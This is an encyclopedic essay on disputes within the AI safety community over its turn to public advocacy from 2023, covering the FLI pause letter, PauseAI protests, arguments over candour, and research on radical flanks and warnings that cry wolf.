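# Objections inside the AI safety community to the 2023 turn to public advocacy

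## The earlier caution and the break with it in 2023

In 2023, people who feared that artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe began to campaign in public. They published open letters, lobbied legislators, protested outside company offices, and asked governments to license the most capable AI systems or pause their development. For about a decade before that, most of them had limited themselves to technical research and talks with AI companies and a few officials, and had discouraged one another from going further. Colleagues and funders who shared their fear argued against this advocacy turn in 2023 and the years after, because they thought it would fail or backfire.

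People on both sides belonged to the AI safety community. This community consists of the researchers, funders, forum writers and organisations whose main worry is catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Some scholars dispute the community's name because they object to reserving the word "safety" for extinction. They point out that a biased police or hiring system is also a safety problem for the person it harms. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Its members do much of their arguing on two websites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong.

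The alignment field was small. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from the spring of 2023, perhaps 300 researchers worldwide worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, while about 100,000 worked on making machine learning more capable.

### Why the community kept quiet

The early plan involved little politics. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained it to Holden Karnofsky, who would soon co-found the foundation Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky thought civilisation was not handling the problem and probably would not start, so MIRI should do the work itself by finding people who could chart the theoretical problems, raising the money to pay them, and holding research workshops. Outreach came up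 as something for small pilot projects.

Most experts also thought that there was time. Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, covered a survey in which AI experts gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2062. The political scientist Allan Dafoe expected a shorter wait. Dafoe (2017) told a conference of effective altruists that AI could surpass humans in strategically important fields within several decades, and that some experts thought it could happen within two. But he called for urgent research on strategy, with policy to come out of that research later.

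Freitas-Groff (2017) recorded the norm of caution in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, after asking whether safety work should include appeals to the public. The predominant view was that only research was useful for now and that "even outreach to elites should wait". Its supporters argued that nobody knew how to make an advanced AI safe, so there was nothing definite to ask a government for. They also argued that regulation might constrain careful developers and leave AI development to careless ones, and that the danger was so distant that working on it resembled working on climate change in 1900. Freitas-Groff was only half persuaded, suspecting that outreach polarises people when it is confrontational but not necessarily when it is friendly.

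Other reasons had come out in about 2016, in an Effective Altruism Forum exchange about why people so afraid of AI did not try to slow it down. One commenter argued that AI researchers disliked attempts to slow their work and were far more powerful than the supporters of AI safety. The commenter said that some researchers thought AI safety was stupid but did not care about it, while others thought it was really important but meant to continue their research anyway. If they heard that safety supporters wanted to stop them, the commenter predicted, the first group would become hostile and the second would withdraw its support. The commenter compared the situation to a dictatorship, where nobody hears talk of revolution because the people who talk about it are in prison. If the comparison was right, the lack of public calls to slow AI was poor evidence of what people privately believed.

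Another commenter disliked the comparison but also advised restraint. The commenter argued that AI researchers were intelligent people who knew the history of needless panics over vaccines, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and who could see the benefits of their own work. Since they were also the ones who would eventually solve the safety problems, the commenter thought it important that they not mistake the safety community's warnings for another panic.

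This commenter also argued that nobody could be sure slowing AI would help. Delay might leave more time for safety research, but it would also prolong the world's exposure to other dangers and let computing hardware accumulate, so that powerful AI arrived more abruptly. Suppose the odds are 60:40 that slowing helps, and that the gain if it helps and the loss if it hurts are both *B*. The expected benefit is then 0.6*B* − 0.4*B* = 0.2*B*, a fifth of what a certain improvement of the same size would bring. In general, a probability *p* of helping gives an expected benefit of (2*p* − 1)*B*, so an advocate would have to be 90 percent sure that slowing helps to expect four-fifths of *B*.

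The rest of the argument was about scale. General AI research was orders of magnitude larger than safety research, so the same amount of money changed safety research far more. Going from $1 million to $10 million matters more than going from $10,001 million to $10,010 million, because the first money funds the easiest discoveries. From both points, the commenter judged safety work at least hundreds of times more effective than trying to change the speed of AI. Someone else used similar figures to argue the opposite. If spreading a norm of caution could cut a $10 billion research effort by 1 percent, it would remove $100 million of general AI research, compared with $9 million added to safety. The participants never settled whether to compare absolute amounts or proportions.

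The result depends on inputs that nobody had measured. If a mistaken slowdown does half as much harm as a successful one does good, the same 60:40 odds give 0.6*B* − 0.2*B* = 0.4*B*, double the first answer. The calculation is also too favorable to campaigning, because a campaigner loses goodwill for certain, whether slowing AI does good or harm.

Funders reasoned in nearly the same way. Luke Muehlhauser ran AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the community's largest funder. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a post from the winter of 2020–21, he asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards, and left the question open. He called this "sign uncertainty", and it often kept the foundation from prioritising a goal. The foundation had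 no settled list of policy goals and mostly funded research, training and expert advice.

The success story that opens Muehlhauser's post shows the kind of influence he had in mind. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and other members took their report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and helped draft the law the senators introduced. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Political strategists would call this an inside game, meaning influence through access and expertise. The story includes little of the outside game, which relies on public pressure and protest. Muehlhauser (2021) gave more detail some months later in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. He addressed it to readers who already knew effective altruism and warned that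 others might easily misunderstand him.

Some people who worked on policy thought the caution had gone too far. One complained on the forum that people outside policy kept saying nobody knew what to ask for, even though governments were already writing AI policy. This person was trying to get a specific, modest recommendation into voluntary US guidance, to isolate and test any system that could improve itself and could do damage if it went wrong.

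### Alexander and Grace in 2022

Scott Alexander discussed slowing AI in an essay published on 8 August 2022, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried the next day. He asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties and an activist might drift into a career in coal. He wrote that AI safety worked like that, with two of the biggest safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two companies doing most to advance the technology. People who believed that AI might end the world could instead treat these companies as environmentalists treat oil firms, and campaign for regulation. Even clumsy regulation might slow AI, as European rules had held back genetically modified crops and American rules had held back nuclear power.

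*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) later summarized the reasons against campaigning to slow AI. A campaign by the safety community would mostly slow the United States, and within the industry it would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless developers would build advanced AI first. Worldwide coordination could in principle prevent such a race, but some of the countries it would need are large, frightening and hard to talk to. The people building AI were also friends of people in the safety community, so campaigning against them would be a betrayal and would lose the goodwill that made the labs willing to listen to safety concerns.

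That last reason is a new form of the old worry about hostile researchers. In 2016 the commenter feared how a powerful profession would react if it felt under attack. By 2022 part of the community worked for the companies, so the community had colleagues and influence there to lose.

Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, made the first sustained challenge to these reasons in her essay of 22 December 2022. In her experience, people worried about extinction had "dismissed and ignored" the idea of actively slowing AI, and she agreed with another forum writer that the idea was close to taboo. She thought the community applied a double standard, because its members were willing to spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike and perfectly good machine but considered it unrealistic to persuade a number of people not to build a dangerous one.

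Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI. She argued only that the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved serious thought before anyone rejected it. She defined slowing AI broadly, to include cutting its funding, moving effort to less risky kinds of research, or halting a category of work until there was good reason to think it safe. The possible methods included persuading researchers, restricting the supply of computing power, and writing opinion pieces. She then disputed the reasons for caution at length, partly by listing valuable technologies that societies have held back, such as human cloning.

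Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, replied within a day in the comments under *Katja Grace* (peterhartree, 2022), a forum post that linked to the essay. He wrote that many of Grace's measures were already happening and that several did not amount to slowing AI, a phrase he would reserve for reducing the rate at which capabilities improve. He agreed that few people were working on that. Grace had acknowledged that the community did think seriously about restraint under other names. It had not openly asked for a slowdown, but within about three months some of its best-known figures were doing so.

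### The events of 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, shortly before Grace's essay, and it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 was then the leading frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest capability of its time. Millions of people could now try such systems. Many in the safety community saw this as the opening of a policy window, a short period when lawmakers are unusually willing to act on a subject.

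At the end of March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter, which Stein-Perlman (2023) posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 March in *FLI open letter*. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and outside experts were to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

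The letter also contained a second programme, for governments and with no time limit: new regulators for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic material, audits and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Its reasons were just as mixed, ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation. The signatories included the eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

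A six-month halt raised a technical problem. Matuschak notes in *Slow down AI* that algorithms and hardware would keep improving while large training runs were paused, so suddenly ending a ban could cause a sudden jump in capability. The unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a pause is usually called overhang. This concern is closely related to the worry about accumulating hardware in the 2016 exchange.

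The letter caught the community unprepared. Years of waiting for better policy ideas had not produced a text that its more cautious members were willing to sign. On 29 March, a reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's post asked why the people who disliked the letter had no better version ready, since they must have seen the moment coming. A commenter called MaxRa guessed that nobody had given public advocacy much priority, that people were unsure what to advocate, and that some important topics in AI governance depended on one or two very busy people.

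Yudkowsky, one of the community's founders, thought the letter asked for too little. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* quotes his 29 March article in *Time*: "We need to shut it all down." He wanted a moratorium enforced by military action, if necessary by an airstrike on a data centre that violated it. This reversed the plan he had described in 2013, which was for a small group of theorists to solve the problem.

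At least one onlooker reacted much as the 2016 commenter had predicted. In *Risk of AI deceleration*, a forum post that followed the letter, a sceptic wrote that he or she had thought alignment impossible but had left the researchers alone because they were doing no harm. The sceptic began to object once the researchers turned to open letters and lobbying. A single forum post is weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

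The campaign widened in May. On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. A week later a few supporters of PauseAI, a new group started by the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, held the group's first protest outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easier for company heads to sign than a demand that they stop work.

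That summer members of the community opened the Center for AI Policy in Washington to lobby lawmakers and their staff. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an AI framework that included a licensing regime. The same month Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company's written commitment to a conditional pause, in which it stops only if a model reaches a stated danger level before stated protections exist. On 21 October PauseAI supporters demonstrated in several countries.

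Governments acted soon afterwards. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ computing operations and to share safety test results. On 1 and 2 November the British government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced state institutes to test advanced models. In December negotiators in Brussels agreed on the EU's AI Act, though the Commission had proposed it in 2021, long before the campaign for a pause.

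No leading company paused. The measures governments took up, such as reporting large training runs and testing models, were closer to the letter's second set of proposals than to its main demand for a pause. The timing doesn't show how much the campaign influenced these measures, since ChatGPT alone had given politicians a reason to act.

### The objections

Some critics said the campaign came too early because the models of 2023 were not yet dangerous. Under Stein-Perlman's post on 30 March, Chris Leong reported the worry that the letter might come across as "crying wolf". Others expected hurried rules to be bad and feared lock-in, where a law or institution persists after its flaws are known, because repeal is hard. Others wanted to save the halt for a time when it would improve safety more, and proposed conditional pauses instead of an immediate one. Critics also revived the fear from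 2016 that machine-learning researchers would take the campaign as an attack and turn against safety work altogether. Another risk was partisan polarization in Washington, where the cause could lose one of the two American parties if support for its policies came to follow party membership. Campaigners also risked looking like a front for companies or rich donors seeking regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

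## The case for campaigning in public

Supporters of the advocacy turn replied that their critics had considered the risks of speaking out but not those of keeping quiet. Some supporters wanted AI development to stop, while others mainly wanted companies and governments to practise cooperating before they needed to. Several also thought that people who privately expected a catastrophe had no right to hide that belief.

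### Whether slowing AI could work

Grace had worked through the standard reasons for caution before the campaign began. To test the fear of losing a race to someone more reckless, Grace treated the contest as a game between two players who each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone also takes everything the other player has, which is worth ten units. Grace then made the technology dangerous. In her second game any building destroys everything both players own, and in her third it does so half the time. One player's payoffs are:

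| Game | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Building always ends in disaster | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Building ends in disaster half the time | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, a player does better by building, whatever the rival does. In the second game, neither player has a reason to build. In the third, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both choose not to build.

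Grace chose the 50 percent chance of disaster arbitrarily, and a different number can change the game. If the chance is *p*, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so a player whose rival holds back should also hold back once *p* is above 45 percent. If the rival builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and staying out is worth −10, so joining in is better until *p* reaches 90 percent. Grace noted that the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, which still produces an arms race under these payoffs. But she also conceded that it was wrong to set the loss from extinction at ten times the cost of building. If that loss is 100 units, the first threshold drops to about 8 percent, within the researchers' range, and the second stays at 90. The game therefore gives good reason to seek an agreement to stop but little reason to stop alone, which is a difficulty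 for a campaign that mostly addressed Western governments.

In a more elaborate model, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. Grace set the chance of doom from an unsafe system at only 7 percent and assumed a rival who spent everything on speed. The best choice was still to put everything into safety, because that brought the rival halfway to a safe system. This result depends on the rival using the research. Grace thought her models probably weren't very good, and concluded only that nobody could tell at a glance whether to race.

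Grace listed technologies that societies have held back, in reply to people who thought such restraint impossible. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries avoid cloning humans without any explicit agreement between them. Progress can be slow even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence that AI can be restrained. A country that forgoes human cloning does not quickly fall behind its rivals, and Grace's list also includes nuclear weapons, which several states built anyway.

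To illustrate the double standard she complained of in the community, Grace argued that if Yudkowsky had been as timid about technical work in 2005 as his colleagues now were about coordination, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up, and there would be no safety community. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence for this. Even one year's delay would give the world eight billion extra person-years, and safety would need only a tiny part of them.

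She answered three other worries more briefly. She argued that ignorant regulators usually slow down whatever they regulate, which was the aim here. She said that asking for caution did not betray AI researchers, since many of them shared the fear and none had a moral right to endanger everyone else. She also thought that strategists who worried about what "we" could do forgot that people outside the safety community could campaign too. Her answer about regulators works only for people who want to slow down AI in general, because a particular safeguard still requires a competent rule.

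### What the March letter was for

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, defended the Future of Life Institute's letter within days in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023). He expected a six-month pause to have very little direct effect. OpenAI might train its next model six months later, but it could spend that time gathering data and improving its techniques, so the model might be almost six months better. He valued the pause "almost entirely for its symbolic value" and for the precedent. He thought the biggest barrier to coordination is often that nobody believes the others will cooperate, and that companies would have less reason to doubt each other after pausing together once. He counted at most four organisations able to train anything beyond GPT-4 in the next six months, so they could agree among themselves without a law. He also considered training the easiest stage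 to control, because it needs a lot of specialised equipment, whereas almost anyone can build on a finished model.

Mowshowitz thought people who wanted coordination later had to begin while it still seemed too early: "When it isn't too early, it is already too late." He drew a parallel with the tests that the nonprofit Alignment Research Center had run on GPT-4, which were too weak to catch a truly dangerous model but were practice for tests that might. He compared critics who wanted every later step worked out first to people who refuse a ceasefire until both sides have settled a trade agreement. To those who thought the institute should have shown the effective altruism community a draft, he replied that consultation would have taken two months and that opponents would have attacked the leaked text.

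He also objected that the letter mixed worries about lost jobs and extinction, which need different remedies. The letter also required confidence that a system's effects would be positive, which he thought came close to a ban.

Mowshowitz, who had defended the 2023 letter, had changed his mind by October 2025. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he recalled that he had declined to sign the letter but had been glad it existed, and added: "This was a mistake. I was wrong." He now thought it had weakened the Center for AI Safety's better statement two months later. Opponents had also spent years using it to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted a pause in 2023, although he could not know whether those opponents would have found something else to use. The letter also failed his original test, since the companies never stopped and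 so set no precedent for stopping again. He did not conclude that people should keep quiet, and he signed the institute's new statement.

### Protesters and insiders

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, made a broader case for protest in September 2023. She came from animal advocacy, where groups press the same companies in different ways. The Humane League negotiates welfare commitments with food producers and also holds protests, while more radical activists break into farms at night, rescue some animals and film the rest. The companies make commitments because the alternative is worse for them. Elmore saw almost only an inside game in AI safety, played by researchers at AI companies and advisers in government. That had made sense when the public thought of AI risk as science fiction, but after ChatGPT, she thought the outside game was a large opportunity that hardly anyone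 was using.

Elmore expected outside pressure to help the insiders. If the public demanded safety tests, independent testers would worry less about losing access to a company's models. A call for a pause would also make licensing and monitoring look moderate. Even paperwork could helpfully delay AI development. She cited an estimate that American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental assessment, and some experts were then talking about catastrophe within five years. Protest would take little from research because it needs different people and little money. Protesters didn't have to draft a law, since legislators would rewrite it anyway, but they needed to show what the public wanted the law to achieve.

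She thought the public already agreed. In the week after the March letter, the polling firm YouGov found that 58 to 61 percent of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. When the research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll, it found 51 percent. But answering a poll takes little effort, and doing so does not show that anyone would vote or march over AI.

Elmore thought the greatest danger was politicisation. If Donald Trump said he wanted to "Pause AI", she wrote, the phrase would become useless overnight. But she expected AI to become a partisan issue whether or not the safety community campaigned, and she thought a broad coalition was the best protection. She also conceded that overhang could in principle make a pause too dangerous, though she expected the benefit of extra research time to outweigh that risk.

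### Candour as a duty

On 24 October 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour published a harsher argument, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They described people who privately wanted AI progress to stop but publicly supported something milder, because they thought a stop was infeasible and wanted to be taken seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably misled listeners. They were especially angry at colleagues who praised responsible scaling policies in public while believing that a saner world would have stopped already.

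The charge was partly about consequences. When Leahy and Alfour asked politicians for a halt, they heard that most of the safety community disagreed with them, so each person who kept quiet made it harder for the next one to speak. But they also held that people should be honest even if honesty seemed to increase the chance of doom. By this standard, showing that a campaign would backfire does not excuse anyone from saying what they believe.

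Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum voted the post's score down to −5. One commenter objected that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they do not deny preferring $20. Another asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and the AI labs really held the belief that Leahy and Alfour accused them of hiding. If not, the new norm would treat ordinary disagreement as dishonesty. Leahy and Alfour could not settle this question by citing private conversations that nobody else had heard.

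A third commenter gave the best evidence for them, which was Altman's testimony at the Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said that he feared causing "significant harm to the world", but still did not mention extinction. Altman was running a company, so his testimony shows little about researchers and policy advisers, but he did tell legislators less than he had said before.

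A follow-up post, *On lies and liars*, rejected the defence that leaving something out is not lying. In the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant called OliviaJ agreed that people who withheld their full beliefs made it harder for everyone else to be honest. But the words "lying" and "cowardice" seemed wrong to her, and she had more sympathy for people working with government since moving to Washington.

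### What silence cost

All these writers assumed that if the safety community stayed silent, somebody else would shape the debate. Elmore predicted that AI companies would control the story, that society would grow dependent on their products, and that a pause might become impossible by the time more people wanted one.

Part of this came true. Alys Key, in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (November 2025), described Leading the Future, a network of political funds that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It planned to support candidates who favoured the industry and oppose those who did not. But the network appeared two years after the safety community began campaigning, so it may have been partly a reaction to the campaign.

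Key also listed what insiders had won, including Biden's executive order, Britain's testing institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Influence that depends on access to officials can disappear when those officials are replaced. But the public campaign didn't prevent these setbacks either, so they don't show that protest would have worked better.

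Alfour (2026) argued in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most policymakers had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. In his view, think tanks worried about persuasion and respectability when the first task was to tell people. He had designed a plan for the advocacy group ControlAI to do this directly, so he was describing a problem that his own programme was meant to solve.

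*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is less encouraging. It reported little strong evidence that prominent warnings since ChatGPT had increased public interest in regulating AI, and argued that people react badly when campaigners tell them about extinction. It proposed talking about more concrete dangers instead. That might suit Elmore, who welcomed allies with other worries, but it is harder to reconcile with a duty to tell the public what one fears most.

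### Whether radicals help moderates

Elmore claims that a bold demand makes milder ones look reasonable, which sociologists call the positive radical flank effect. A radical flank is a faction whose demands or methods are more extreme than those of the rest of its movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). Each participant first read about one activist group, whose demands and methods the researchers varied separately. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

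The second experiment used invented climate groups. In the radical versions, the first group had radical demands (an end to all fossil fuels within a year), radical methods (damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars), or both. Radical methods raised average support for the moderate group from 69.31 to 73.15, about a seventh of a standard deviation, and willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions from 48.88 to 53.13. In the first experiment, on animal rights, they raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

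PauseAI makes a far-reaching demand and does not let its members break the law. In these experiments, that combination did not help moderate groups and reduced support for the group that used it. Support for an animal rights group was 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals, compared with 4.46 when its aims were moderate. The comparison is limited because a pause was far more popular in polls than banning meat would be. Elmore was also thinking partly of companies and officials giving in to pressure, which a survey of public sympathy cannot measure.

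Simpson and colleagues warned that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and so could easily contrast them. Testori (2026) pointed out in *Do Words Matter* that earlier work had described activists neutrally, while real news coverage is often slanted.

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a protest in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking London's M25 motorway. In surveys of 1,415 people before and after the protest, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with the moderate group Friends of the Earth. Key reported a similar case from the research organisation Social Change Lab. The public disliked Insulate Britain's roadblocks, but the protests drew a lot of attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes.

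Other experiments found that extreme protests did harm. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, participants who read about extreme protests became less willing to support the protesting group, join the climate movement or back policies such as a carbon tax. More extreme protests caused larger drops, and the moderate group gained no support. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reported that extreme protests lowered support for the protesters but raised concern about climate change. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, found that moderate activists gained support by distancing themselves from radicals.

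These studies make it plausible that disruptive protest sometimes helps moderates slightly. They give little evidence that an extreme demand alone does so. They also concern causes that the public has known about for decades. *Go mobilize*, an analysis of European protests against genetically modified crops, noted in 2023 that nobody had done significant research on AI protests.

### The movement since 2025

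Protesters adopted more demanding tactics while the movement was still small. In 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of the group Stop AI, lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days to protest against Anthropic, and Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reported that the hunger strikes attracted press coverage but no response from either company. *AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) put civil society's share of the world's AI funding at less than 0.1 percent and described the groups as divided between those focused on present harms and those focused on extinction.

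In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that avoided some of the problems of its 2023 letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The statement set no time limit and did not restrict existing models. Its signatories included Bengio and Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who had served in Democratic administrations. It had 32,214 signatories when Mowshowitz wrote about it. In the institute's own poll, 64 percent of respondents agreed with it and 5 percent favoured the status quo.

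The policy writer Dean Ball called the statement counterproductive. He thought its signatories would not enjoy signing any real attempt to enforce the ban, and he feared a global body with unchecked power. Tegmark replied that campaigners rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to enforce, and that he preferred practical, incremental work. The dispute resembled the one over the March letter, when critics also asked for details and supporters thought a shared goal had to come first.

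In the spring of 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), the man linked to the attack had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Moderates fear this kind of radical-flank incident most, because opponents can use it against the whole movement.

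Yudkowsky responded on 13 April with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argued that violence was wrong and also useless, since other researchers and companies would replace any that an attacker stopped. Closing 5 percent of AI research, he argued, would not save 5 percent of the people. He thought only a ban that applied everywhere could work, so he wanted a treaty to gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. States would enforce the treaty, if necessary with the airstrikes he had mentioned in 2023. He took the slow spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that rivals can agree on such limits without a world dictatorship.

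The forum writer Kuperman replied in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* that a law on this scale needs an electoral movement. Kuperman argued that popularity isn't enough, since marijuana was still illegal under federal law even though most Americans had supported legalizing it since 2013. Kuperman wanted Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Open Philanthropy, to run for president. One commenter answered that a small chance of electing an ally might be worth less than a better chance of persuading the likely winner.

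By autumn 2026 the campaign had allies well outside the safety community. In September a group of heads of state called for control of frontier models. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded for the Future of Life Institute by asking for immediate limits on the use of AI to improve itself. On 20 October activists held a national walkout to "Freeze AI", and KQED covered their rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement among the partners. About 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, compared with a handful outside Microsoft's Brussels office in 2023.

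Grace had said that people outside the community could take up the cause, and they did, but they brought their own demands. On 5 December 2026 Extinction Rebellion and another group, Pull the Plug, led hundreds of people through London to demand AI regulation and, on environmental grounds, a halt to the expansion of data centres. Yudkowsky had argued in April that keeping data centres out of one place would do nothing to prevent extinction, because companies could build them elsewhere.

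## The objection that the campaign came too early

In June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the campaign might have been "too successful too soon". He had helped build Cambridge University's research on existential risk, and he wanted the cause to succeed. He feared that the public was hearing that disaster was close, and would stop listening if it did not come.

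### What would happen if AI was slow

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought AI that could threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. His intuition roughly matched another forecaster's range of 15 to 40 years, though he admitted he had no rigorous model behind it. He did not rule out danger within a decade, and he thought even a small chance of it justified preventive work.

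The public was getting a more urgent message. When Ó hÉigeartaigh talked to colleagues outside the field, they often seemed to think that dangerous AI was close. Hinton had spoken of 5 to 20 years, not always with caveats. Other campaigners sounded more alarming. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile account of what it called a year of AI panic, quoted Tegmark as saying that there would be no humans on the planet "in the not-too-distant future", and Leahy as saying "I'm not even sure we'll get out of this decade". Neither man gave a date that has since passed, but a listener could easily have concluded that both expected disaster soon.

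Ó hÉigeartaigh then imagined the year 2028 in a world where AI progress had been slow. People would be enjoying the benefits AI companies had promised and living with the harms predicted by AI ethics researchers, who study present problems such as bias. Nothing catastrophic would have happened, and the alarm of 2023 would be "starting to look a bit silly". He compared that alarm to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report whose warnings of collapse many people later mocked. Scientists and politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning about AI would be embarrassed. Yet the most dangerous period would only be starting, so campaigners would need their support just when they were hardest to persuade.

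He suggested that campaigners say openly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it could easily take more than a decade, but that preparation was slow and so had to start early. He advised them not to gloat about winning a public debate that they might lose again within five years, and not to assume that most AI researchers now agreed with them. He also advised them to avoid antagonising AI ethics researchers, who would probably look right in 2028, and to work with those researchers on shared proposals such as outside testing and liability.

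Ó hÉigeartaigh thought early outreach on this scale might well prove necessary even if the danger was decades away, since it takes years to recruit experts, write regulation and negotiate agreements. He objected mainly to how campaigners talked about timing.

Research on warnings supports his advice to state uncertainty. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) described an experiment in which participants used forecasts of freezing weather to make decisions that affected their virtual earnings. False alarms made them trust the warnings less and make worse decisions, but the effect on compliance was subtle. Giving the probability of freezing improved compliance more than reducing false alarms did.

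*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in ten studies with 5,342 participants. People thought a warning less justified if the disaster did not happen, and even judges and lawyers made this mistake. But participants placed less blame on the person who gave the warning if that person had said how likely the disaster was. The cases were imaginary and each involved a single warning, so they show little about how the public tires of a campaign over many years.

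His advice about ethics researchers addressed an existing quarrel. That same month Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, called the talk of extinction a "ghost story" that distracted from the problems regulators needed to solve. A forum writer who checked the evidence some months later found little sign of such distraction. The Ford Foundation, for example, had given the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. Public searches about extinction from AI, however, had fallen back after the spring, so at least some of the campaign's success was brief.

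### Whether progress would keep the worry credible

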